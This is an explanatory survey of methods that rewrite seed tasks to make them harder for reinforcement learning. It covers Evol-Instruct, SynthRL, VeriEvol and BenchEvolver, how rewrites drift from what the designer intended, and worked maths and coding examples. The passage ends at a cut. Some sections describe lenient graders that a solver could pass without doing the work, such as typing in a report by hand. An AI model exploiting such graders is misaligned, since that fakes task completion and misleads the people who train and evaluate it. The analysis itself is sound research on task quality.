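# Rewriting seed tasks to make them harder for reinforcement learning, and how the results depart from what the designer meant

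## What a training task consists of, and three ways a rewrite can spoil it

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model attempts a task, such as a maths problem or a coding job, several times. A computer program scores each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The current wave of this training began with OpenAI's o1, a model trained on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. Developers have since extended the method to spreadsheets, business software and long command-line sessions.

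Reinforcement learning requires many tasks, and people write good ones slowly. So developers start with a small set of *seed tasks*, usually written or checked by people, and have a language model rewrite each one to make it harder. Often the model then rewrites the result again. Evol-Instruct, a set of prompts for making instructions more complex, was an early example of this method.

Rewriting seed tasks is attractive partly because it is cheap. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI laboratories for the research organisation Epoch AI, and heard figures of 200 to 2,000 dollars for a single task. In *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) turned 639 seeds into 37,484 tasks at about five cents each. The first figure is a customer's price and the second a producer's running cost, so they aren't directly comparable, but the gap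 is several thousandfold and would remain large even after a big correction for that difference.

A language model can make a task harder by accident. A problem gets harder when it needs more steps, but on any measure that only counts failures, it also gets harder when a word in it is ambiguous, a file it depends on is missing, or the answer key is wrong. Researchers have proposed three broad ways to avoid this: rewriting the question and discarding the failed rewrites, changing the solution first and writing the instruction last, or replacing free rewriting with a fixed program that generates problems and raising its settings.

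### The four parts of a task

Barber and Denain describe a task as a prompt plus a grader, set in an environment that determines what the model can do and what happens when it does it. Tasks made by rewriting usually carry a fourth part, a stored solution. That gives:

- the *instruction*, the text that the solver receives;
- the *environment*, meaning the files, software or simulated website that the solver can act on (a maths word problem usually has none);
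- the *grader*, the program or answer key that turns the solver's output into a reward, most often 1 or 0 (many papers call it a verifier);
- the *reference solution*, which the solver never sees, and which is there to show that the task has a solution at all.

In a terminal task, where the model works by typing commands into a shell, these parts are files. Li and colleagues use a text file for the instruction, a file specifying how to build an isolated workspace, a script that solves the task, and a set of test programs. The model gets the instruction and the workspace but cannot open the solution or the tests. When it stops, the tests check the state it has left behind rather than requiring a fixed sequence of commands, so the model can solve the task in a way that nobody planned.

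Some graders need no stored answer. *RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2026) checks a sorted list by running a sorting program, and checks a Sudoku grid against the rules of Sudoku, since a puzzle may have several valid solutions. But for a maths word problem, the grader often just compares the model's answer with a stored number, so the grading is reliable only if that number is right.

Other researchers divide the task differently. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Envs-FORGE*, count the data files as a fifth part, and *Occamy-1.0* (2026) divides the task into a public request, a starting state, a specification of the tools and a private grading contract. Wu and colleagues describe the parts as coupled, meaning that changing the instruction without updating the solution or the tests may make the task impossible to grade or leave it no longer matching its stated objective. This coupling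 matters more than the number of parts, because a model that makes a question more elaborate must also update everything else to match.

### Why trainers want harder tasks

The standard training algorithms compare a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce the ones that score above the group's average. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, none scores above the average, and the task contributes nothing to that step of training.

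How often this happens depends on the *solve rate*, the share of a given model's attempts that the grader accepts, written *p*. With *n* independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one pass and at least one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

If the model solves a task half the time, the chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is about 99%. That chance drops to about 34% if the model solves the task one time in twenty, and to about 8% if it solves it 99 times in a hundred.

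Few problems in existing collections are at a useful difficulty for a strong model. In *MagicBeanStalk*, Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026) pooled about 78,000 openly available maths problems and had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, attempt each one eight times. Only 12.2% of the problems produced a mix of passes and failures. The model never solved 6.3%, and it solved the rest, roughly four fifths of the collection, every time. Training on the whole collection raised the model's average score across eight maths benchmarks by 1.1 points, while training on the best filtered subset raised it by 5.8. Filtering helps, but it can only select from existing problems, most of which are too easy for a model this strong.

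Whether a task is always or never solved depends on the model and on how many tokens and attempts it is allowed. On a subset without the easiest problems, Lu and colleagues found that switching to a different model moved 32.3% of the problems from one category to another. Letting gpt-oss-120b write up to 64,000 tokens rather than 16,000 cut the never-solved share from 33.1% to 10.6%. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) defines a problem as unsolvable *for a given model within a given number of attempts*, and uses 64 attempts as its own threshold. Whether a model can learn from an always-solved task also depends on the training algorithm. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) describes a modified method that recovers some signal from such tasks. When 40% of the training data was always solved, the method raised the average score from 37.97 to 39.78. This gain is real but small, and there is still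 demand for harder problems.

One founder told Barber and Denain that a task with a pass rate of zero might be infeasible, unless a second person has solved it blind. Several of their interviewees want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, before they use a task.

### Three forms of drift

The *designer intent* of a seed task is what its writer wanted a successful solver to do. *Drift* is any departure of a rewritten task from that intent, and it takes three main forms.

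The rewrite can carry an **added assumption**. The new instruction leaves a choice open, but the grader accepts only one option, so a sensible solver who chooses another fails. *T1* (2026), a project that trains terminal agents on rewritten tasks, uses the term *hidden requirement* for a criterion that the grader enforces but the agent never saw, and treats a task with one as unusable. File formats are a common source of this problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) required graders to handle a range of reasonable formats when a task left the format of a deliverable open.

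A rewrite can also cause **lost solvability**, where the new version contradicts itself or depends on something that doesn't exist. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (Yao, Pang et al., 2026) gives the example of a task that asks for a login-token validator whose outputs match those of a reference program. The environment lacks files that the task and its grader need, so no agent can complete it.

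The last form is a **changed reward**, in which the grader rewards something other than what the instruction requires. In another of Yao and colleagues' examples, the solver must repair some configuration files and then write a script that builds a report from them. The grader checks the finished report for certain lines but never runs the script, so a solver could type those lines in by hand. A grader can also reject correct work. One instruction required the agent to make a web server listen on 127.0.0.1:8080. The agent wrote exactly that, but the grader rejected it because its search pattern matched only the shorter form without the address.

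These forms overlap. The web-server task has a changed reward, but one could equally call the problem an unstated assumption about formatting. Yao and colleagues had the same difficulty when they sorted tasks into eight categories, seven of them kinds of defect. Two models read the same 120 tasks and chose the same category for only 22.5% of them, though they agreed on whether the task was defective in 83.3% of cases.

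Yao and colleagues had GPT-5.4 check tasks from three machine-made collections for defects by reading each task's instruction, grader and environment. It judged 35.8% of the tasks free of defects in TMax, 10.1% in TermiGen and 3.3% in TerminalTraj. The defect it reported most often in all three was a grader that a solver could satisfy without doing the task. Similarly, *Veritas* (2026) audited the official graders of established benchmarks and found more errors of leniency than of strictness.

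The percentages may be off in either direction. GPT-5.4 read the files without running anything, and some of its verdicts are severe: it marked down one grader partly for not checking that a program was written in C. But when Claude Opus 4.8 re-read a sample from TMax without seeing the first labels, it confirmed 94 of 105 defective tasks and only 6 of 15 clean ones, so the clean shares may be too high. Li and colleagues also list TMax and TermiGen among the collections that do not reuse their own tasks as seeds. The audit therefore shows how machine-written tasks go wrong, but it doesn't measure how far a rewritten task moves from its seed.

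### Consistency and fidelity

A task is *consistent* when its four parts agree with one another, and *faithful* when it still matches what the designer intended. A task can have one property without the other, and most of the available checks test for consistency.

Li and colleagues accept a rewritten task on two conditions. The first, *oracle validity*, is that the reference solution passes the grader in a fresh environment. The second, *contract validity*, is that everything the grader checks is either stated in the instruction or can be worked out from the workspace. Both are sensible, but a grader that tests almost nothing can meet both, because it has no hidden requirements and the reference solution passes it easily. Consistency also requires the grader to test everything the instruction asks for, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* makes that a separate rule.

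*UI-Mate* (2026), a Tencent report on agents that operate desktop software, adds a check on the starting point by requiring the grader to return 0 on the untouched environment and 1 on the reference end state. The report acknowledges that this establishes only internal consistency, because the reference and the grader can share a blind spot. Its developers therefore also test whether the grader accepts a slightly damaged version of a successful result, and whether it rejects a different but legitimate result.

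Even a task that survived all of this could be unfaithful. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DÉJÀQ*, describe a system in which a model rewrites maths problems while it trains on them. During development they noticed smaller models turning English problems into Spanish, or a mixture of the two, while the maths stayed valid and the answers still matched the questions. Whether this counts as drift depends on what the designers wanted, and they seem to have been undecided. Training on the Spanish problems didn't improve results on their English-only benchmarks, but they suspected it might make the model more robust in ways those benchmarks don't measure. They suggested using a second model as a filter if the aim was to stay within a fixed domain. Someone has to know the purpose of the training to decide whether to keep or filter such problems, because inspecting the question and its answer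 key can't settle it.

### A worked example: the fog bank

One problem from Röpke and colleagues shows how small a fault can be. In the seed, a fog bank rolls in from the ocean over a city 72 miles across, covering 9 miles every 256 minutes, and the solver must find how long it takes to cover the whole city. The city is 72 / 9 = 8 stretches of 9 miles across, so the answer is 8 × 256 = 2,048 minutes.

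A 7-billion-parameter model then rewrote the problem, using a prompt to change the reasoning, update the answer to match, and keep it "solvable, consistent, clearly worded". In the new version, the fog starts at 64 miles per 256 minutes, and its speed "decreases uniformly to half that speed by the time it reaches the end" of the same 72-mile city. The new answer key is 384.

The starting speed is 64 / 256 = 0.25 miles per minute and the final speed is 0.125. The answer depends on what "uniformly" refers to. If the fog loses the same amount of speed in every *minute*, its average speed is halfway between the two, 0.1875 miles per minute, and the crossing takes 72 / 0.1875 = 384 minutes, which matches the key.

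If it loses the same amount of speed in every *mile*, then its speed after *x* miles is 0.25 − 0.125*x*/72, and adding up the time spent on each small stretch of the city gives

$$\int_0^{72} \frac{dx}{0.25 - 0.125\,x/72} = 576 \ln 2 \approx 399 \text{ minutes}$$

The crossing takes longer because the fog has slowed to 0.1875 miles per minute at the halfway mark, compared with about 0.198 on the first reading.

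The answer 384 is reasonable, because uniform deceleration in physics normally means uniform in time, and the seeds come from a collection of grade-school problems, where nobody expects a logarithm. But the solver is given only the problem, which describes the slowing by reference to a place, the far edge of the city, and includes no rate per minute. A solver who takes the second reading and does the calculus correctly answers 399, and a grader that compares answers with the key gives that answer no credit for correctness.

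Röpke and colleagues do not raise this objection themselves. They print the problem only to illustrate one of their rewriting operators, beside two gentler rewrites that keep 2,048 as the answer. A single example is not evidence of how often such flaws occur.

The flaw in the fog bank task is an added assumption. The task is solvable and the key is defensible, and specifying that the fog loses a constant amount of speed *per minute* would repair it. The rewrite may also be faithful, since it changed the reasoning as the designers asked. But a further rewrite could make the flaw worse, for example by having the fog slow uniformly to a standstill at the far edge. On the per-minute reading, the crossing would then take 576 minutes. On the per-mile reading, the fog would keep slowing as it neared the edge and never reach it, so the problem would have no answer.

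Checking the answer key against the model's own working would not have exposed any of this, because the operator uses the same model to propose the change and to solve the changed task. If the model took "uniformly" to mean "per minute" when it calculated 384, its working matches the key.

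## The case for rewriting the question and filtering out failures

Developers who take this view expect some rewrites to go wrong, as happened with the fog bank, and plan to discard them. They observe that a language model can make almost any question harder when told to, even in subjects the developer knows little about. A failed rewrite wastes only a few model calls if a later check catches it. The developer can therefore design the rewriting step for difficulty and the filter for correctness, and improve either one without changing the other.

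Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) argue in *WizardLM* that people are poorly suited to writing hard questions, because few annotators are experts and the mental effort tires them too much to keep going.

### How Evol-Instruct works

Xu and colleagues started from the 52,000 instructions in Alpaca, a Stanford dataset that a language model had expanded from just 175 hand-written examples. In each round, their program takes every instruction and picks one of six rewriting prompts at random, with equal probability. Five of these are for *in-depth* rewriting, which makes the existing instruction harder:

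- *add constraints* puts in one more requirement;
- *deepening* asks about the subject in more depth or breadth;
- *concretizing* replaces general concepts with more specific ones;
- *increase reasoning steps* explicitly requests reasoning in several steps;
- *complicate input* adds a block of data or code to work with, such as an XML file, a database table or a shell command.

The remaining prompt is for *in-breadth* rewriting, which deliberately replaces the task. The model writes a new instruction in the same domain, about as long and difficult as the old one, but on a rarer topic. If no rewrite fails, an instruction that goes through four rounds has a 1 − (5/6)⁴ chance, or about 52%, of being replaced at least once. About half of the instructions in the last round are therefore related to their seeds only by domain.

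The in-depth prompts are designed to raise difficulty in small steps. The model has to make the instruction "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, keep it reasonable and answerable by a person, and add no more than 10 to 20 words. The prompt for complicating the input has no word limit, presumably because a block of data wouldn't fit within it. Xu and colleagues kept the steps small because they expected a dataset full of extremely complex instructions to make the trained model generalise worse.

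ChatGPT does the rewriting and then answers the new instruction. The program discards the rewrite if any of these is true:

- ChatGPT, shown the old and new instructions, judges them equal, with the same requirements and the same depth and breadth;
- the reply contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, which often means that the model struggled to answer;
- the reply consists only of punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of");
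- the new instruction has copied phrases from the rewriting prompt, such as "given prompt" or "rewritten prompt".

When a rewrite fails, its parent goes back into the pool to be rewritten again in the next round. Four rounds took 624,000 calls to the model and produced 250,000 instructions, including the seeds. If every rewrite had survived, the total would have been 260,000, so the filter removed only about one rewrite in twenty, based on these rounded figures.

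None of the four rules tests whether the new instruction still means what the seed meant. Only the equality check compares the rewrite with its parent, and it is meant to catch rewrites that changed too little. A rewrite on a different subject is "not equal" to its parent, so it passes. The "sorry" rule comes closest to testing solvability, but it only works if the model detects that something is wrong. If a question contradicts itself and ChatGPT still answers it confidently, the question stays in. The fog bank rewrite would probably have passed all four rules, since it differs from its parent and the model that wrote it answered it without difficulty.

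### Why supervised fine-tuning could tolerate this

Xu and colleagues used their rewritten instructions for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies. ChatGPT wrote each reply after seeing the rewritten instruction, so the reply fits the instruction however far it has moved from its seed. If the fog bank problem appeared in such a dataset, a reply that assumed the speed falls steadily over time and arrived at 384 minutes would be reasonable to imitate. The dataset has no separate answer key to contradict that reply, and no grader marks a different interpretation wrong.

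Drift from the seed was also close to the method's purpose. A general-purpose assistant needs training on a wide range of sensible questions with sensible replies, and it doesn't matter much whether a rewritten question still tests what the original did.

The results were good by the standards of 2023. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 70,000 of the instructions and had ten annotators compare it with Vicuna, a model of the same size trained on 70,000 conversations between real users and ChatGPT. The new model's win rate was 12.4 points higher on a 218-item test set the team built and 3.8 points higher on Vicuna's 80-item set.

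Bad rewrites still did some harm. In *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*, Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran Evol-Instruct for three rounds with 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models as rewriters, while a separate model wrote all the replies. The smaller rewriter produced the better training data for two rounds. In the third, the student model's instruction-following and coding scores dropped, although its maths scores held up. A model that rated difficulty classed nearly 70% of the small rewriter's third-round Alpaca instructions as "very hard". Hui and colleagues describe such instructions as overly complex and difficult to understand, which is different from being hard to solve. Evol-Instruct limits how much a single rewrite can add, but not the total added over several rewrites.

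### Letting a model write the rules

Hand-written rewriting prompts also transfer badly between domains. Asking for a faster algorithm makes a coding task harder but makes little sense in a chat. *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces Auto Evol-Instruct, a method in which a model devises the rewriting rules.

The method begins with a general prompt that has the rewriting model list ways to make an instruction more complex, combine several of them into a plan, carry out the plan by adding 10 to 20 words, and review the result for anything unreasonable. The model applies this prompt to a small batch of instructions for one or more rounds. A second model, the optimiser, reads the resulting chains of rewrites, notes what went wrong and revises the prompt. It does this five times in parallel to produce five candidate prompts. The rewriting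 model tries each candidate on the same 50 held-out instructions, and the one with the lowest failure rate goes into the next step.

A program works out the failure rate from the wording of the replies, looking for three kinds of failure:

- *Stagnant complexity*: the rewrite is no harder than its parent and may not even be a request any more. In one case the instruction was to define "computer vision". The rewriter put the definition into the instruction, and the answering model replied that this was correct and asked whether there was anything else. The program looks for openings such as "Understood" or "Thank you" in replies that end with a question mark.
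- *Insufficient qualification*: the rewrite lacks a detail that the solver needs. After a rewrite about fetching news headlines, the answering model asked which news service to use (the original hadn't named one either). Such replies typically start with "Sure" and end with a question mark.
- *Loss of key information*: an instruction to classify a dog, a cat and an ant gained seven categories and a list of criteria, but lost the animals. The program looks for "please provide".

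This filter is more thorough than the "sorry" rule, but it too detects a bad question only if the answering model responds in one of a few expected ways.

Zeng and colleagues found many more problems when they used a model to check rewrites of 200 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. They list nine kinds of issue, with an example of each. Some rewrites contained contradictions or impossible arithmetic. One gave away the answer, and another described a dog-walker's week in detail but contained no question. A rewrite of a question about how many crackers somebody ate added the condition that he eat them on one foot, blindfolded, while reciting the alphabet backward. Of the nine categories, "changing the original instruction" comes closest to drift from the seed.

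Their example of that issue is a problem about Talia, who will be 20 in seven years. Her mother is three times Talia's present age, and in three years her father will be as old as her mother is now. Talia is 13, so her mother is 39 and her father is 36. The rewritten version leaves out Talia's age and the fact that her mother is three times as old, and it doesn't ask a question. It states only that the father is X years older than Talia, where X is the difference between her mother's age at Talia's birth and her father's age in three years. With the original numbers, X is 39 − 26 = 13, which would make the father 26.

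The model's diagnoses are sometimes wrong. It faulted one rewrite for giving two different prices for chicken, but the previous version already contained both. So the list is good evidence that these faults occur, but weaker evidence about which rewrite introduced them.

This kind of reading can lead the optimiser to add a rule to the prompt after an absurd rewrite, but the final choice between candidate prompts depends on the wording of the replies. A model can answer the blindfold question fluently, and the program would then record a success.

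The rewritten data was still useful. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small open model, on about 7,000 problems. It scored 56.9% on GSM8K with the original problems, 63.2% with rewrites from hand-designed Evol-Instruct rules, and 70.7% with rewrites from the automatic method. In a separate experiment, performance fell rapidly after 12 optimisation steps, perhaps because unnecessary material had built up in the prompt. These were again fine-tuning experiments, with replies written for the rewritten problems.

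### SynthRL: keeping the old answer

Mistakes do more harm in reinforcement learning because the answer key has to exist before the solver starts. If the key is wrong, training rewards attempts that give the same wrong answer and gives no reward to attempts that get the problem right.

In *SynthRL*, Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025) deal with this by keeping each seed's image and answer fixed. Their seeds are 8,072 maths questions about images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, the model they want to train, attempts each seed 16 times, and they rewrite only those it solves at least 12 times. They give a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the image and the question, and prompt it to write a significantly harder question with the same answer. They withhold the answer so that it would work from the image rather than produce a superficial paraphrase around a known result.

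The model in training then attempts the new question 16 times. If *c* is the number of attempts that reach the seed's answer, the program accepts the new question when

$$4 \le c_{\text{new}} \le c_{\text{seed}} - 2$$

The lower bound checks for correctness and the upper bound checks for difficulty. This produced 3,380 new questions. On average, the model solved their original versions in 15.1 of 16 attempts and the rewrites in 6.3.

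The lower bound is a clever way to test whether a rewrite kept the original answer. If a rewrite had changed the answer from 47 to something else, most solvers would have no reason to answer 47 in a quarter of their attempts. The team removed yes/no questions and converted multiple-choice questions to open ones to make lucky guesses unlikely. They describe the resulting correctness as near-perfect.

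That description seems too strong, because the test shows that some attempts reach the old answer but doesn't check whether a different answer is just as good. One example from Wu and colleagues shows the difference. In the seed, a right-angled triangle ABC has AC extended to a point E, and a line CD runs through C parallel to AB. Angle ECD is given as 43 degrees, and the answer is 47. The rewrite leaves out the 43 and instead states that angles ABC and CAB add up to 90 degrees and that "the difference between" ABC and ECD is 4 degrees. The solver must find ABC.

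Since CD is parallel to AB, angle ECD equals CAB. The problem's two angles therefore add up to 90 degrees and differ by 4, so they must be 47 and 43. But the text doesn't specify which is larger. Unless the figure does, ABC could be either, and a solver who answers 43 gets no reward. The rewrite also puts D where the parallel line meets the ray CE. Both pass through C and can't meet anywhere else, so read literally, D is the same point as C and there is no angle ECD. Six of the 16 attempts reached 47, and the question passed.

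A matching answer is also weak evidence when the answer is common. In another printed example, the seed question asks for the angle between two skew lines in a prism, and the rewrite asks for the angle between one of those lines and a new line, defined as a set of points. Both answers are 90 degrees, which is a common answer in geometry problems. The pipeline's pseudocode does include a judge model that scores the quality of each new question, given the seed question and answer. This is the only step that compares the two questions, although its stated purpose is to assess linguistic quality.

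The filter helped in training. With 4,000 seeds, the average score across five benchmarks was 56.5 for the seeds alone, 55.8 with unfiltered rewrites added, and 57.2 with the full filter. So adding unfiltered rewrites seems to have hurt slightly, while adding filtered ones helped slightly. The gaps are small, and each score comes from the checkpoint that did best on those same five benchmarks.

It's less clear that the filter works by removing wrong answers. When Wu and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the checker instead of the model in training, the average fell to 55.7, about the same as with no filter. If the main benefit came from catching wrong answers, a capable outside model should do at least reasonably well. Their explanation is that the checker has to match the model in training to measure difficulty properly.

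### VeriEvol: changing the answer and trying to refute it

Keeping the old answer restricts what the rewriter can ask. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *VeriEvol*, keep only the image, let the answer change, and concentrate on checking the new one. They argue that answers for reinforcement learning need stricter checks than answers for fine-tuning, because training reinforces a wrong answer over many attempts instead of showing it once. Three of them, Can Xu, Qingfeng Sun and Kai Zheng, also co-wrote *WizardLM*, which introduced Evol-Instruct, so *VeriEvol* is partly a revision of that method by the people who invented it.

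Their design uses different rewriting operations for different types of problem. For a geometry diagram, the rewriter might add an auxiliary construction or work backwards from a target value. For a chart, it might compare two series or convert units. Each type also has its own grounds for rejection, several of which concern added assumptions. The design rejects a question about a probability diagram if it relies on an unstated assumption that events are independent. It also rejects a pattern puzzle with several valid completions, unless further constraints leave only one.

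Li and colleagues ran a simpler version of the scheme, with twelve topics and one prompt template each, so that people could write and audit every template by hand. They also wanted to avoid clashes between operations, such as adding multiple-choice options to a question whose answer is a continuous quantity. The topics include text recognition, medical imaging and content creation, but none is called geometry or charts. Each template has checking rules for its topic, but the detailed grounds for rejection are part of the larger design, which the team presents as an upper bound on what it explored.

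A rewritten question first has to pass a *question gate* made up of five checks. The question must refer to evidence that is visible in the image, and it must be consistent with the image. A model that sees only the text must fail to answer it. It must be harder than its parent by more than a trivial amount, and it can't be a near-duplicate of a question already accepted. If it passes, the answer goes through four stages:

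1. **Solvers.** Two runs answer the question separately, one with little randomness in its sampling and one with more. If they disagree, a third run breaks the tie.
2. **Checkers.** A model looks for evidence *against* the proposed answer. On multiple-choice questions it tries to eliminate options without being told which one the solver chose, and on numerical questions it substitutes the answer back into the problem and looks for contradictions. Other tools run the arithmetic as code and check quoted figures against the image.
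3. **Decider.** Another model call weighs the objections. It revises the answer if an objection is sound, keeps the answer if the objection is poor, and rejects the task if it trusts neither side.
4. **Acceptance gate.** A fixed program requires a valid format, support from the image, approval from the checker, passing code assertions and agreement between solvers. A single failure is enough to reject the task.

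Asking the checker to refute the answer makes sense, because a model asked to confirm an answer may simply follow the solver's reasoning. Li and colleagues used the pipeline, running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, to solve 300 questions from each of six benchmarks. Average accuracy rose from 80.9% for a single call to 85.4%, and the pipeline took 15 to 20 times as long. Reinforcement learning with checked answers raised the average benchmark score by 2.06 points over training with unchecked ones. But benchmark questions are mostly well posed, so the accuracy test doesn't measure how often the pipeline recognises an unsound question.

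Li and colleagues' taxonomy of failures covers mistakes made by trained models. Its five classes are visual grounding (misreading the image), a broken chain of reasoning, a slip in algebra or arithmetic, a badly formatted answer, and a shortcut that relies on the text alone. It has no class for faults in a rewritten task, so anyone who used it to audit such tasks would have to record an ambiguous or impossible question as a mistake by the solver. One annotator applied the taxonomy to the errors that two models made on 60 benchmark problems. Visual-grounding errors fell from 13 with the original training questions to 6 with the full method, while text-only shortcuts stayed at 3. Li and colleagues draw no quantitative conclusions from a sample of this size.

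The audit also included roughly 3 problems, out of 60, where all the solvers and the checker misread the image in the same way and the gates accepted the wrong answer. The solvers are independent only in that each run samples its own reasoning. Li and colleagues suggest adding checkers that use a different underlying model and different tools.

Adding a second filter can increase the share of faulty tasks in a dataset if it misses the same ones as the first. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 rewrites are faulty, and that a filter removes 90% of the faulty rewrites but also 40% of the sound ones. That leaves 30 faulty tasks and 420 sound ones, so 6.7% of the remaining tasks are faulty. A second filter with the same error rates would reduce this to 1.2% if its errors were independent of the first filter's. But if it missed the same faulty tasks as the first and still rejected 40% of the remaining sound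 ones, 30 faulty tasks and 252 sound ones would be left, and the faulty share would rise to 10.6%.

### Right answers to questions nobody intended

Even a perfect answer-checker would leave a serious problem, because it can verify that 14.75 is the right answer to a question but can't show that anyone wanted the question.

That number comes from one of the before-and-after pairs that Li and colleagues print as successes. The seed shows a diagram of the Moon's phases and asks in which phase the whole side facing Earth is lit. The rewrite gives the length of the lunar cycle as 29.5 days and asks for how many days the Moon is more lit than at first quarter but less than full. The answer is half the cycle, 14.75 days. The new question is sensible, but it tests reasoning about fractions of a cycle instead of whether the solver can identify a phase. It also hardly needs the picture, because anyone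 who knows that a first-quarter moon looks half lit can work out the answer from the text. The text-only check was supposed to prevent this, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that rewritten questions may still leak textual cues.

In another pair, the seed question shows a labelled microscope and asks where one would look through it. The rewrite starts with the microscope switched off, unfocused and at its lowest power, and asks for the minimum number of labelled controls needed to get a focused, properly lit view at the second-highest magnification. The answer key is 5, which includes the lever that adjusts the condenser aperture. A solver who thinks the aperture could already be set correctly might answer 4. The rewrite passed every gate even though it tests something different from its seed and may also assume that the aperture needs adjusting.

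No gate in these systems would have rejected either question for changing the subject. *VeriEvol* compares a rewrite with its seed to check that it's harder. *SynthRL* comes closer to preserving the subject because it keeps the image and the answer, though the prism example suggests that these can constrain the subject only loosely. Auto Evol-Instruct treats a changed problem as a fault, but it uses the model's feedback to improve the prompt and has no step that removes the individual question.

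A defender of the approach can reply that the rewrites were never meant to preserve these seeds. Li and colleagues want questions that require reasoning about an image, and for that purpose a calculation is better than a vocabulary question. This reply is fair when the purpose is that broad, but much less convincing when a developer has chosen a seed because it tests something specific.

On this view, the natural response in that case is to add a gate that checks the rewrite against the designer's intent. *VeriEvol* lets developers plug in new checks, so adding the gate would be mechanically easy. But it would need a record of the intent, and a seed in that system contains only an image, a question and sometimes an answer. A model could infer the purpose from the question, but the gate would then be comparing the rewrite with a guess, possibly made by the same model that wrote the rewrite.

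## The case for changing the solution first and writing the instruction last

Developers who rewrite a seed task's question need a filter to check whether the new question still has a right answer. Others start with the seed's working solution, have a language model turn it into a more demanding one, and only then write an instruction that asks for what the new solution does. On this view, the new task is solvable because the instruction was written to fit an existing solution.

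They also expect that making the solution harder first will make the task harder by giving the solution more work to do. A model that starts by making the wording harder can produce a task that seems difficult only because it is vague.

A model working this way on the fog bank problem might have begun with a short program that moves the fog forward minute by minute and reduces its speed by the same amount each time. The program would settle whether the speed falls per minute or per mile. But the approach still depends heavily on how the model puts the program into words. If it wrote that the fog "slows uniformly", the problem would be ambiguous again.

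### How BenchEvolver builds a task

*BenchEvolver* (2026), a method by Wu, Li and colleagues for making coding problems harder, takes most of its seeds from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive-programming problems in which a program reads some input and must print the right output. The team argues that writing the statement first is fragile when the same model proposes a task and checks it, because ambiguities and hidden assumptions can slip through. Their method runs in the other direction:

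1. A model receives the parent problem with its solution and changes the solution into a harder one. It also explains the new idea and why the parent's solution would now fail.
2. The pipeline runs the new solution to produce sample outputs.
3. A model writes the problem statement from the code, the samples and some notes on the change.
4. A model writes a program that generates hidden test inputs. The pipeline runs the new solution on them and stores whatever it prints as the correct answers.

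In the first step, Wu and colleagues require a "dominant algorithmic lift", meaning one substantial change that makes the parent problem's algorithm insufficient. The new problem might need a faster method or a richer data structure, but a longer story or an obscure edge case doesn't count.

One of their examples starts from a seed called Copy Arrays. The solver gets a list of numbers and must count the lists that have the same differences between neighbours as the original and whose entries all stay within given bounds. Each such list is the original with a single number *d* added to every entry, so each pair of bounds limits *d* to an interval, and the solver only has to find where the intervals overlap. For the list 1, 2, 3, 4 with bounds 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, *d* can be 0 or 1, so the answer is 2.

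The evolved problem replaces differences with XOR, an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. If *x* is the first entry of the copy, the solver must count the values of *x* that satisfy

$$u_i \le x \oplus p_i \le v_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

where *u* and *v* are the bounds and *p* is the XOR of each original entry with the first. With the same list and bounds as before, the third condition is 3 ≤ *x* ⊕ 2 ≤ 4. This holds for *x* = 1 and *x* = 6 but for nothing in between. The permitted values no longer form an interval, so the parent's shortcut fails, and the solver has to reason about the binary digits one at a time. The target models solved the seed in all eight attempts and the new problem in four of eight.

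This is a much better kind of difficulty than a blindfold and a backward alphabet, because the change is small and easy to state precisely, and it makes the old method fail for a mathematical reason.

The prompt for the third step also addresses added assumptions. The model that writes the statement must treat the code as the primary source of truth, give explicit bounds for every input, and avoid hinting at the algorithm. If several answers would be equally good, it must check the code for which one the solution picks and state that rule. This at least gives the solver the rule, even if the rule is arbitrary.

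### Checking the statement against the solution

The fourth step is circular because the expected outputs come from running the reference solution, which therefore passes its own tests even when it has a bug. A guarantee of solvability is of little use without another way to determine the correct outputs.

For the competitive-programming tasks, Wu and colleagues therefore compare answers from three sources on the sample inputs. The first is the evolved solution. The second is a *brute-force solver*, a slow, simple program that a model writes from the statement alone. The third is an *output oracle*, a model that works out the expected output, also from the statement alone.

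Another of their seeds shows how this can locate a fault. It asks for the label of the person who has the largest value that nobody else has, and the evolved version asks the same thing about any stretch of a list. In the list 2, 9, 9, 7, 9, 2, 4, 5, 8, the largest value that appears only once is 8, in position 9, so the correct output is 9. If the evolved solution had a bug and printed the value instead of the position, it would output 8 while the brute-force solver and the oracle both output 9. If only the brute-force solver output 8, the mistake would probably be in that program, and if the brute-force solver and the oracle disagreed, the statement might be unclear. Some inputs would not expose the bug. In 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, which is also among the printed examples, the largest unique value is 3 and it is in position 3, so printing the value would still give the correct output.

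When the three disagree, a model repairs whichever part seems to be at fault. Each candidate gets three repairs in total, and the pipeline rejects it if they don't resolve the disagreement. The brute-force solver then also runs on the hidden tests where it is fast enough. It often can't finish the largest ones, and the pipeline doesn't count that against the task. This seems reasonable, since careful programmers routinely test a fast algorithm against a slow one on small inputs.

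A more serious limit is that the brute-force solver and the oracle both depend on a model's reading of the statement. If both rest on the same unstated assumption as the reference solution, all three agree, as they might well have on the fog bank.

Candidates that pass go to two target models, which attempt each one four times. The pipeline accepts a task if it is at least one difficulty level above the seed, is no easier than its parent, and is not labeled "artificial" by a final judge model, which checks for difficulty that comes from vague wording, misleading formats or unnatural edge cases. Changing the solution first therefore reduces the work of filtering, but the pipeline still needs a language model to filter the results at the end.

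### The memory of past attempts

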